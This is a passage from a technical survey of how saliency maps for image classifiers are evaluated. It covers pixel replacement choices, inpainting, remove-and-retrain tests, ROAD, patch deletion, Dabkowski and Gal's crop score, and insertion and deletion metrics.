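When removal means setting a pixel to zero, the best order ranks pixels by $w_ix_i$, so pixel 2 comes first because it contributes 5 of the 12 points. When removal means darkening a pixel by 1, the best order ranks them by $w_i$ alone, and pixel 1 comes first because the output is most sensitive to it. Both orders describe the classifier correctly. A plain gradient map ranks pixels by $w_i$, while another common method, multiplying the gradient by the image, ranks them by $w_ix_i$. The plain gradient map will therefore score as more faithful in a test that darkens pixels, and the multiplied map in a test that sets them to zero.

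Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove the result for zeros in *Back to the Baseline*. They show that on a linear classifier several methods then give the best possible order. These include occlusion and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the photo. They also state a related result for random noise between 0 and 1, added to each removed pixel, and conclude that the plain gradient is the best ranking for this test, but they have the sign backwards. Such noise has a mean of 0.5, so it raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. The total is lowest when the pixels with the smallest weights go first, so the plain gradient gives the worst order, as the last column of the table shows. Their result would hold for noise with a negative mean, and with a mean of zero every order would tie on average. Their main point, that the replacement determines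 the best method, still holds.

On a linear classifier, Integrated Gradients with reference image $r$ gives each pixel exactly $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and it gets the best possible score whenever the test uses the same $r$. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that a test should use the reference the map was made with, because the map only shows how the photo differs from that reference. This is reasonable for checking one map but awkward for comparing methods, since a shared replacement favours whichever method was built around it, and separate replacements subject the methods to different tests.

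### Eleven replacements compared

Real networks are not linear, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect directly. They made more than 20,000 maps for a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), and scored them using 11 replacements for the removed parts. Five were flat colours: zero, a random colour, the photo's own average, and the dataset's average and median. Two were types of noise. Two shuffled the photo's pixels, either across the whole image or within a small area. The last two scrambled the strength or the position of its spatial frequencies (the waves of different widths that add up to an image).

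On both networks, the deletion score ranked saliency methods very differently depending on the values that replaced the removed pixels. The insertion score, which starts from an image made entirely of the replacement values and restores the most salient pixels first, gave a much steadier ranking on ResNet50 but only a slightly steadier one on the transformer.

Picard and colleagues warn against trusting the insertion score, the steadier of the two. They measured how far each edited image was from the training data, using the distance to its nearest training image in the network's internal features. The steps that supplied 80% of the insertion score mostly used out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those the classifier was trained on, whereas the corresponding steps for deletion mostly used images close to ordinary photos. The insertion score may therefore favor maps that quickly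 bring a strange image closer to what the network treats as normal. A large distance doesn't prove that the network's output is wrong, but the network's training gives no reason to rely on that output.

They also found a trade-off among the 11 replacements. Those that removed more information, measured by how far the raw outputs fell, also moved the images further from the training data. Several replacements were far from neutral, since a ResNet50 still predicted a class with high probability for some images that consisted only of the replacement.

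Picard and colleagues propose to let the network itself define an empty image. They search for an image that brings all the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible, so that only the final layer's constant terms produce the outputs. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average $a$ and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the waves line up:

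$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert g\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(a e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $g$ is the network without its final layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into pixels. This gave very different pictures for each of nine networks, so an image that is empty for one network isn't empty for another.

This replacement offered a better trade-off than the others, partly because Picard and colleagues searched for an image that keeps the network's raw outputs low and then measured removal by the same outputs. They acknowledge that the search may miss the true minimum. The network's response to the whole replacement image is close to zero, but a test pastes only pieces of it into a photo, and a piece may not stay neutral beside real content. Each network also has its own replacement, which makes maps harder to compare across networks.

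### Filling the gap with generated content

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with content that suits the rest of the photo. The result can look entirely natural, which avoids the problem of strange images, but the model may put back what the test was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a husky in the snow and a classifier that relies on the snow. The inpainting model replaces removed snow with more snow, and it also fills in snow where the dog is removed, which strengthens the evidence the classifier uses. A map that correctly marks the snow would therefore score badly. In another of their examples, one map picked random pixels and another picked a structured region, but the inpainted photos had the same content, so both maps would have received the same deletion score.

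The method is more likely to work when it is clear what should replace the removed region. Afshar and colleagues tested it on microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contain cancer. They filled the regions marked by saliency maps using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Because they trained the model only on healthy tissue, it is unlikely to put a tumour back. They report that this raised the precision of their predictions of how well saliency methods perform from 42% to 71%. The approach would be less suitable for a classifier that relied on a feature also found in healthy tissue, such as the colour of the stain, because the filling would preserve it.

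Cohen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text, to fill the most salient patches with the class that the classifier ranked second. If the classifier labels a photo "cat" and ranks "dog" second, the prompt is "dog". The map scores only if the classifier's answer changes to that class, so an accidental switch to "jigsaw puzzle" does not count. This test separated real saliency methods from random maps more clearly than blanking, blurring or filling with the average colour did, and on convolutional networks it ranked Grad-CAM or a related method above SmoothGrad.

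Its limits are fairly severe. Stable Diffusion can't draw some of ImageNet's finer categories, so Cohen and colleagues had to leave those out. They fill at most half of the photo, because beyond that the model often adds a new object of the second class. Smaller fills can also change the classifier's answer by adding evidence for "dog", even if the replaced patches never mattered to "cat". To counter this, they weight each success by whether the map for "dog" on the edited photo falls on the filled patches or on places already marked for "dog". They make that map with the method they are testing, so the method's systematic errors can affect its own score. Cohen and colleagues also point out that their ranking agrees with people's preferences better than the older tests do, but this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

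### Retraining the classifier on altered images

Another approach is to train a classifier on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They make a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the result. If the new network is much less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed, the highest-ranked pixels carried useful information.

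One experiment illustrates the case for retraining. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photo cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the first network failed largely because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

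They also tested the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which were informative. A ranking that put all 12 useless inputs first looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until removal reached the informative inputs.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and SmoothGrad did no better than random rankings on three photo collections, and often did worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

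ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey of attribution methods, still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but notes that researchers have applied it at small scale because of the computation required.

Hooker and colleagues also raise a more basic objection themselves, that the retrained network isn't the one the map explains. In the earlier example of a toy classifier, part A or part B alone is enough for recognition. If the original network relied only on A, a map that marks A is correct, but a new network trained on images without A can learn to use B. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues reply by recommending tests at several levels of removal, to look for a sharp fall in accuracy when the last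 copy of the information is removed. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but it doesn't establish which copy the original network used.

Cai and colleagues found another way in which ROAR can give a correct map a poor score. ROAR removes the parts of an image with the highest numbers first. Suppose stripes are evidence for both "tiger" and "zebra", but stronger evidence for "zebra". On a photo of a tiger, the map gives the stripes a negative number, so ROAR leaves them in. On a photo of a zebra, the stripes rank at the top, so ROAR removes them. Only tigers have stripes in the altered dataset, which makes stripes more informative than they were before, and the new network can use them as a perfect sign of a tiger.

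This fits Hooker and colleagues' results, since the two successful variants use squares and variances, which are never negative. But the sign can't explain everything, because squaring the maps without averaging over noise helped only a little.

Cai and colleagues suggest ranking pixels by the absolute value of their saliency scores, or keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. To save time, they retrain only the final layer of the original network, using a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the usual number of passes. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original network unchanged. Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top pixels, with full retraining, and found that this test hardly distinguished between saliency methods.

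The main evidence for the new tests is that they rank Integrated Gradients first on three small datasets, as Cai and colleagues say theory predicts. But the tests fill the removed pixels with the same reference that Integrated Gradients uses, and in the linear case this alone guarantees the best order. On SwinT, a large transformer, Integrated Gradients did about as badly as a random ranking. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the way the method adds up gradients.

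### The outline of the removed region

Retraining creates a further problem, because the shape of a removed region can reveal what was in it. If a map marks a polar bear precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bear-shaped patch of grey, and a new network can learn to recognise the shape. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested how much the shape reveals by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values from the photos. On CIFAR-10, this network was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for a network trained on full photos.

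Their explanation uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side is all the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, $I(C; x' \mid M)$ is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what a test ought to measure. $I(C; M)$ is the information from the mask by itself. The last term can cancel this contribution from the mask, but it is zero if one can recover the mask from the altered image. This is easy when the removed pixels are filled with a constant colour. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to find the replaced pixels, and it made almost no errors.

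The ROAD test, short for "remove and debias", fills the holes left by removed pixels in a way that is hard to spot. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It does not retrain the model.

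Rong and colleagues judged the new filling by whether different versions of the test agree. Removing the most salient pixels first and removing the least salient first ought to give similar rankings of saliency methods. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a constant colour and retraining, and rose to 0.61 with the new filling. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most salient pixels were removed first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least salient were, so Rong and colleagues think retraining can be dropped. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

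A correlation of zero between two versions of the test showed that at least one was badly wrong, though agreement between them doesn't show that either is right. Rong and colleagues say the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones. Cai and colleagues object that the filling doesn't account for the reference on which many maps depend. Afshar and colleagues add that the filled areas look blurry and still stand out. Because a pixel usually resembles its neighbours, filling it with their average partly restores what the test removed, especially where the map marks isolated pixels.

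ROAD has not replaced the older practice of filling removed pixels with a constant average colour. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) scores a new saliency method with both kinds of filling.

### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the leak by removing patches at random during training. They divide each photo into a grid of 16 patches and train the existing network for a further 30 rounds, blanking out one random patch in half of the photos. The network learns to handle missing patches, and because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the class, the position of the hole carries no information about the class, so $I(C; M) = 0$. The same adapted network can then be used to test every saliency method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

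For the test itself, they delete each patch in turn and record how far the raw output for the class falls. They add up the map's values within each patch and compare the two rankings. For $N$ photos with $P$ patches each, the in-domain single deletion score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(a_{n,1}, \dots, a_{n,P}\big),\ \big(\Delta_{n,1}, \dots, \Delta_{n,P}\big)\Big),$$

where $a_{n,m}$ is the sum of the map over patch $m$ of photo $n$, $\Delta_{n,m}$ is the fall in the output when that patch is missing, and $r$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

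The score barely depended on the replacement. When the network was trained on whichever replacement was used, the ranking of methods with zeros had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and 0.96 with the ranking for blur. These rankings are far more stable than the deletion rankings of Picard and colleagues, though Hesse and colleagues tried only three replacements. This suggests that much of the instability in deletion rankings comes from using replacements the network wasn't trained on.

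On a ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients scored highest among the methods that work on any network, but it reached only 0.25. It used random noise as its reference and beat the version with a zero reference, even though the test filled patches with zeros. Matching the reference to the fill value therefore doesn't always help on deep networks, although it guarantees an advantage on a linear classifier. The better methods also scored higher when negative values were kept than when the sign was ignored.

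The additional training took about seven hours for a ResNet-50, and it changes the network that the maps are supposed to explain. The change seems small. The probability for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and the adapted network, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and accuracy on ordinary photos rose slightly. But with patches this large, the score doesn't measure whether a map's details are right. Hesse and colleagues tried 64 smaller patches and got a similar ranking of the methods, but most then scored close to zero.

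Deleting one patch at a time also misses evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image. In the photo with six seals, removing any one seal hardly changes the score because the other five remain. Hesse and colleagues accept this, arguing that every explanation has to simplify and that no level of simplification is the correct one. But their standard is itself a saliency map made by occlusion, so an occlusion method that hid the same 16 patches with the same replacement would score a perfect 1 on the adapted network while still treating each seal as nearly irrelevant.

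## Dabkowski and Gal's training objective and crop score

Dabkowski and Gal look for a whole region rather than testing one patch at a time. The region should be small, sufficient and destroying, and the mask that marks it should be smooth. They turn these four conditions into a formula for training a saliency model. They also propose a separate score for comparing maps from any method, but it tests only whether a small region is sufficient.

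### One term for each condition

For a given photo and class, the best mask $M$ is the one that minimises

$$L(M) = \lambda_1\, TV(M) + \lambda_2\, AV(M) - \log p_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\text{rest}}^{\lambda_4}.$$

Here $p_{\text{keep}}$ is the class probability when only the marked region remains, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the probability when the inverted mask $1-M$ removes that region. $TV$ is the total variation penalty described earlier, $AV$ is the average value of the mask, and the four $\lambda$s are settings that balance the terms.

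The first term keeps the mask smooth. Without it, the mask can become an adversarial pattern like the one on the tabby cat.

The second term keeps the region small. Without it, a mask that keeps the whole photo would be close to perfect, because it is completely smooth, it preserves all the information the classifier uses, and the inverted mask $1-M$ leaves only the replacement.

The third term penalizes regions that are not sufficient for the prediction. It is 0.11 when the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 on the region alone, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Without this term, the mask would only have to destroy the prediction, so marking A would be enough for the toy classifier that needs both A and B. Destroying a prediction is also easier to do with artifacts. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, searched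 separately for masks that preserve the prediction and masks that destroy it, and saw more artifacts in the second kind. They suspect this is because a mask can lower the probability of one class by raising that of any of the other 999.

The fourth term requires the mask to select a destroying region. Without it, a mask could keep one seal and ignore the other five. The exponent $\lambda_4$ is below 1 so that removing the last traces of evidence still noticeably lowers the loss. With Dabkowski and Gal's ImageNet settings, $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$, lowering the remaining probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the term from 1.26 to 0.32. With an exponent of 1, the same change would reduce it by only about 0.05.

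The other two published settings, $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, don't fit the formula as printed. A sharp-edged square that covers a quarter of a 224 × 224 photo has a total variation of 448, which makes the first term 4,480. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% improves the third term by only 4.6. Keeping the whole photo adds nothing to the first term and 0.001 to the second, so the formula would strongly favour masks that keep everything. Dabkowski and Gal's masks look nothing like that, so their program presumably scaled the two penalties differently, perhaps by averaging the total variation over all pixels and summing the mask values.

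Combining these conditions is still common. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network with penalties on area and total variation, terms that preserve the classifier's answer, and constraints meant to make the region necessary. They also require the masked photo to produce similar activations inside the classifier. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) aims only for sufficiency, and cautions that its masks do not fully describe how the model reached its decision.

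### A network that draws the masks

Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce the masks instead of minimising the formula separately for every photo, as Fong and Vedaldi did with theirs. They object that separate minimisation is slow and overfits the mask to the photo. Preventing adversarial patterns then requires a large smoothness penalty, which makes the masks blurry. They expected that a network that has to handle many photos would be less able to produce a pattern tailored to each one.

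The masking model takes in a photo and the name of a class. Its first part is a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photos, and its weights stay fixed. It represents the photo at several scales, the coarsest of which has one cell for every 32 × 32 pixels. A filter then weakens the cells that don't match the requested class $s$ by multiplying each cell's list of features, $x_{ij}$, by $\sigma(x_{ij}^T C_s)$. Here $C_s$ is a list of numbers learned for that class, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The remaining layers enlarge the result step by step, bringing back finer features at each step to sharpen the outline.

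Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking model for each of three classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50), using 250,000 photos each time. After training, the masking model no longer needs the classifier.

At first the masking model always received the correct class, so it learned to ignore this input and mark the dominant object in every photo. Dabkowski and Gal therefore gave it a fake class 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the area term of the formula. The best response to a fake class is then an empty mask, so the model has to use the class it is given.

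In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues found the same fault in a later masking model, from *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). For photos showing both an elephant and a zebra, that model produced the same mask for both classes, and the mask contained both animals.

The fake classes also make an empty map better evidence that the object is absent than that the classifier found no sign of it. The classifier plays no part in training on fake classes, because the area term depends only on the mask. If the classifier mistook a spaniel for an Irish setter, the training would still push the map for "Irish setter" towards being empty, although the classifier must have used something in the photo.

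More generally, the masking model may have biases unrelated to the classifier. A reviewer of Dabkowski and Gal's paper thought it was unclear which network the maps described. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the model might be biased and leave the question to future work. They trained a masking model from scratch for CIFAR-10, and its maps also looked sensible. This shows that the method doesn't depend on a pretrained ResNet-50, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful.

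### From a map to a score

The crop score takes a saliency map from any method and grades it in a few steps. The tester first picks a cut-off and treats everything above it as salient. The next step is to find the tightest upright rectangle that contains all the salient pixels, crop the photo to it, and stretch the crop to the size the classifier expects. The classifier then gives a probability $p$ for the class. If $a$ is the area of the crop as a fraction of the photo, the score is

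$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p),$$

and lower is better. Dabkowski and Gal treat all areas below 5% as 5%, because the logarithm of a very small area would otherwise dominate the score. The lowest possible score is therefore $\log 0.05$, or about −3.00, which requires a crop of at most 5% and a probability of 1. There is no highest score, since $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

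Unlike masking, cropping doesn't require replacing the removed pixels, so it avoids the problems with black, blur and noise fills. A rectangular crop is also too simple a shape to form an adversarial pattern.

But stretching the crop changes the picture too. A square crop with 5% of the area of a 224 × 224 photo is about 50 pixels wide, so it must be enlarged about 4.5 times. The method ignores the crop's proportions, so a long, thin crop is also distorted. The reviewer of Dabkowski and Gal's paper objected that a network has to learn to recognise objects at different sizes, and probably does so only within limits. A low probability may then mean that the classifier fails on an enlarged whisker, even if that whisker mattered in the original photo. Dabkowski and Gal say only that resizing seems to work well in practice.

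### The exchange rate between area and probability

The score treats halving the area as exactly as valuable as doubling the probability. Suppose one map leads to a crop with 25% of the photo, on which the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9. Another leads to a crop with 4% of the photo and a probability of 0.2. In natural logarithms, their scores are

$$\log 0.25 - \log 0.9 = -1.28, \qquad \log 0.05 - \log 0.2 = -1.39.$$

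The second map scores better, even though its 4% area is counted as 5% and the classifier is 80% sure that the second crop shows something else. A sufficient region is defined as the smallest region that reaches a minimum confidence, but the score allows a small area to make up for low confidence.

Dabkowski and Gal use information theory to interpret the score as the relative amount of information between two yes-or-no variables, one with probability $p$ and the other with probability $a$. Information theory assigns an event of probability $q$ an information content of $-\log q$, which is higher for rarer events. Ignoring the 5% minimum, the score does equal the information content of an event with probability $p$ minus that of an event with probability $a$. But the first event is the classifier predicting the class, and the second could only be something like a random point in the photo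 landing inside the crop. These events are unrelated, so the difference in their information content doesn't measure how much information the crop gives about the class.

The standard way to compare two such variables is relative entropy,

$$p \log\frac{p}{a} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-a},$$

which measures how far apart their distributions are. It is 0.95 for the first crop above and 0.14 for the second, again counting the area as 5%. By this measure the confident crop is well ahead. Relative entropy wouldn't make a good score either, since it is also large when $p$ is far below $a$, but the example shows that the crop score is a different quantity.

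Their other description, the concentration of information in the crop, is easier to defend. Apart from the 5% minimum, the score is $s = -\log(p/a)$, the negative logarithm of the probability per unit of area. This ratio is like a density, except that probability doesn't add up over an area as mass does: two halves of a photo can each give a probability of 0.9, but the whole photo can't give 1.8. Once a crop is recognised with near certainty, only a smaller crop can increase the density, so when a photo contains plenty of evidence, the score favours a map that leaves most of it out.

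In the example of the six seals, if a crop of one seal has 5% of the area and a probability of 0.9, it scores −2.89. A crop of all six might have 60% of the area and a probability of 0.99, which gives −0.50. The training objective favours marking all the seals, because its fourth term penalises leaving any unmarked, but the resulting map scores much worse than a map of one seal.

*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) similarly objects that the score rates a map of a whole dog worse than a map of its face. It proposes measuring the share of the map's total saliency that lies inside a box a person has drawn around the object. This would favour the map of the whole dog, but it measures plausibility instead of faithfulness.

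### What a rectangle hides

The map affects the score only through the positions of the rectangle's four sides. Suppose a classifier needs two small details in opposite corners of a photo, and a map marks exactly those details, which cover 4% of the pixels. The tightest rectangle around them is the whole photo. If the classifier gives the whole photo a probability of 0.95, the map scores 0.05, the same as a useless map that marks everything. A single wrongly marked pixel in a far corner can worsen the score of an otherwise compact map just as much.

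The rectangle can also contain evidence that the map left out. For example, a classifier might recognise polar bears by the bear itself, while the map wrongly marks only a ring of snow around the animal. The crop still contains the bear, so the classifier recognises it, and the map gets the same score as one that marks both the bear and the snow. Cropping therefore tests whether the rectangle is sufficient for recognition, which it can be even when the marked pixels are not.

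The crop score has no term for smoothness. Gupta and colleagues searched for masks with different amounts of smoothing on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photos from ten classes. Their usual version scored −0.90. Cutting the smoothness penalty to a tenth improved the score to −1.01, and drawing the mask at full resolution instead of enlarging a coarse one improved it to −1.18. Someone choosing among these versions by crop score would therefore have dropped the safeguards that Dabkowski and Gal consider necessary against adversarial masks.

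### Results on GoogLeNet

In 2017, Dabkowski and Gal compared their masking model with two older methods and three kinds of box on the ImageNet validation photos, using GoogLeNet as the classifier. The older methods were the plain gradient and excitation backprop, which passes the class score backwards through the network to find the locations that contributed to it. Localisation error is the share of photos for which the rectangle around the map doesn't overlap enough with a box a person drew around the object.

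| Source of the rectangle | Localisation error (%) | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.0 | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9 | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop | 39.0 | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7 | 0.451 |
| Central box with half the area | 46.3 | 0.645 |
| Whole photo | 59.7 | 1.366 |

The masking model did best among the saliency methods. Its lead of 0.097 over excitation backprop means that the geometric mean of its probability per unit of area over the photos was about 10% higher. Its training also gave it an advantage, because the training objective already rewards a high probability on a small region, and the older methods weren't designed for either.

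The central box scores 0.721 better than the whole photo, almost entirely because it is smaller. Halving the area contributes ln 2, or 0.693, and better recognition contributes only 0.028. A rectangle that does not depend on the photo or the classifier therefore gets about two-thirds of the masking model's improvement.

Dabkowski and Gal say that good pairs of classifier and saliency method give negative values, but none of the averages in their table is negative, not even for the boxes drawn by people. A negative score on one photo isn't hard to get. The probability $p$ only has to be greater than $a$, or greater than 0.05 if the crop covers less than 5% of the photo, so a crop with half the photo and a probability of 0.51 would score below zero.

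The averages are positive largely because the logarithm turns a very low probability into a large positive score. If nine photos each score −1.28 and a tenth has a crop with 25% of the area and a probability of one in a million, the average is 0.09. The averages also include photos that GoogLeNet gets wrong even when given the whole photo, and no map can improve those scores much. Because the score depends on both the classifier and the map, a few photos that the classifier can't handle can make a method look bad.

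Dabkowski and Gal claim that their model's boxes are about as interpretable as boxes drawn by people, and they cite the small gap between the two scores as support. However, the score doesn't measure whether people understand the map. The table's two columns also rank all six rows the same way, so on this evidence alone, the crop score might be just another measure of how well a map finds the object.

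### How later work used the score

Chang and colleagues showed that the two measures can disagree. They tested a ResNet on all 50,000 validation photos and included their own method, FIDO, which searches for a small region that preserves the class score when the rest of the photo is replaced with other content. The table gives some of their results.

| Source of the rectangle | Localisation error (%) | Crop score |
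|---|---|---|
| FIDO, generated content as filling | 57.0 | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking model | 47.8 | 0.076 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.0 | 0.392 |
| Central box with half the area | 46.9 | 0.414 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9 | 0.433 |
| Gradient | 52.1 | 0.577 |
| FIDO, average colour as filling | 53.1 | 0.836 |
| Whole photo | 59.7 | 1.029 |

FIDO with generated content was the only entry with a negative average, yet it located objects only slightly better than a rectangle around the whole photo. Chang and colleagues had expected their maps to match human-drawn boxes poorly, since the maps mark small areas and sometimes context, such as the net around a fish. These contrasting results support using the crop score as a separate measure. The human-drawn boxes are also not an upper limit, because they include parts of the object that the classifier doesn't need.

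The central box is more of a problem because it beat Grad-CAM and the gradient, though it contains no information about the classifier. This may be partly because Chang and colleagues chose the cut-offs for these older methods to minimise localisation error, then reused them for the crop score, where other cut-offs might have scored better. ImageNet photos also usually have the object in the middle, which helps any central rectangle.

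Gupta and colleagues tested this explanation on Imagenette. A blob in the centre of every photo scored −0.97, better than Dabkowski and Gal's maps at −0.85. When they cropped the photos so that the object was often off-centre, the blob's score worsened to 0.458, by far the worst result. However, the real methods then all scored −0.25, barely better than random maps at −0.24. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because they used a coarse set of cut-offs from earlier work.

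On the ordinary Imagenette photos, random maps scored −0.35, the same as multiplying the gradient by the image (gradient × image), so a negative average doesn't show that a map is good. On CIFAR-10, random maps, gradient × image and both versions of Gupta and colleagues' method all scored 0.22, and SmoothGrad scored 0.23. Gupta and colleagues call the score uninformative on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that photos of 32 × 32 pixels leave little room for a useful crop.

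Because the score depends on the classifier as well as the map, it can also be used to compare classifiers with the same saliency method. *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021) does this with gradient maps on photos of birds, and treats a lower score as a sign of a more interpretable classifier. But a classifier that is more confident in the right answer would also score lower, even with the same rectangles.

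In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used the cut-off differently to test a version of LIME that fills hidden segments with generated content. For each photo, they tried 20 cut-offs and kept the lowest score. On 100 photos and the network Inception v3, the best version of their method averaged −1.816, and ordinary LIME averaged −1.625. These scores aren't comparable with the much higher ones from 2017, for two reasons. Keeping the best of 20 attempts can only lower the score, and they explained the class that the network ranked first, which avoids the photos where the true class has a tiny probability.

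All four versions of the new method had a better average score than LIME, but the improvement was small compared with the differences between photos. The middle half of the best version's scores ranged from −2.43 to −1.36. Lindl and colleagues didn't include random maps or a central box, so it is hard to know how much of the score any map would get just from choosing the best of 20 rectangles.

Importance can also be divided by area without cropping. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) propose a "compact activation score" for maps that mark small details, such as a bird's head or feet. The score is the marked features' share of the total activation for the class, divided by the fraction of the feature map's cells that are marked. Higher is better, and their new method scored 9.53 on a ResNet-50 trained on birds, against 4.58 for Grad-CAM. The score uses no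 rectangle or resizing, so two details in opposite corners no longer count as the whole photo. But it doesn't involve running the classifier on the marked details alone, so a high score doesn't establish that they are sufficient.

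## Scoring a whole ranking by insertion and deletion

The crop score evaluates a single region, so it depends on where the tester cuts off the map. The tester can avoid choosing a cut-off by removing pixels in order from most to least salient, running the classifier after each step, and averaging the class scores. The map does well if the class score falls early. This method also avoids having to choose a rectangle or decide how to weigh area against probability.

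The idea is older than the crop score. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used a saliency map to rank places in the image, then removed them in that order. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) added the reverse test, which restores pixels to an emptied image, and named the two tests deletion and insertion. Similar reasoning also changed how some researchers make maps. Fong and Vedaldi's formula balances a region's size against its effect. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) instead fixes the size, searches for the mask with the greatest effect, and repeats this for larger sizes.

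### The formulas

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ most salient of an image's $n$ pixels, and $\bar{T}_k$ all the others. As before, $f_c(R)$ is the class score when the pixels in $R$ keep their values and a replacement fills the rest. The two scores are

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c(\bar{T}_k), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c(T_k).$$

Deletion starts with the whole photo and ends with every pixel replaced, and a low score is good. Insertion reverses this process, so a high score is good. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the class score against the fraction of pixels changed and take the area under the curve, which is almost the same as these averages when the steps are small. Testers usually change many pixels per step to save time.

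Samek and colleagues use the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one photo and $L$ steps it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f_c(T_n) - f_c(\bar{T}_k)\big),$$

where $f_c(T_n)$ is the score on the untouched photo. This equals the original score minus the average score during removal. With the same replacement and steps, it therefore ranks the maps of a photo exactly as deletion does, except that higher is better. Samek and colleagues removed squares of 9 × 9 pixels and stopped after 100 of them, or 15.7% of the photo, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant places. They filled the squares with random colours and repeated each test ten times.

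The researchers' own method scored best in both papers. For Samek and colleagues, this was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which they had helped to develop. It passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, blacks out thousands of random combinations of regions and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image. On a ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE builds its maps with nearly the same operation that the deletion test uses to grade them, which probably helps its score.

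Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, acknowledge that their own method has this advantage. The method replaces smaller and smaller regions with their average colour. On one photo collection, it ranked first of nine methods on insertion but seventh on deletion.

The two tests can differ on the toy classifier from earlier, for which parts A and B matter and part C doesn't. One map correctly ranks the parts A, B, C. Another wrongly ranks B last, giving A, C, B.

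| Classifier | Deletion, A-B-C | Deletion, A-C-B | Insertion, A-B-C | Insertion, A-C-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "either" | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| "both needed" | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

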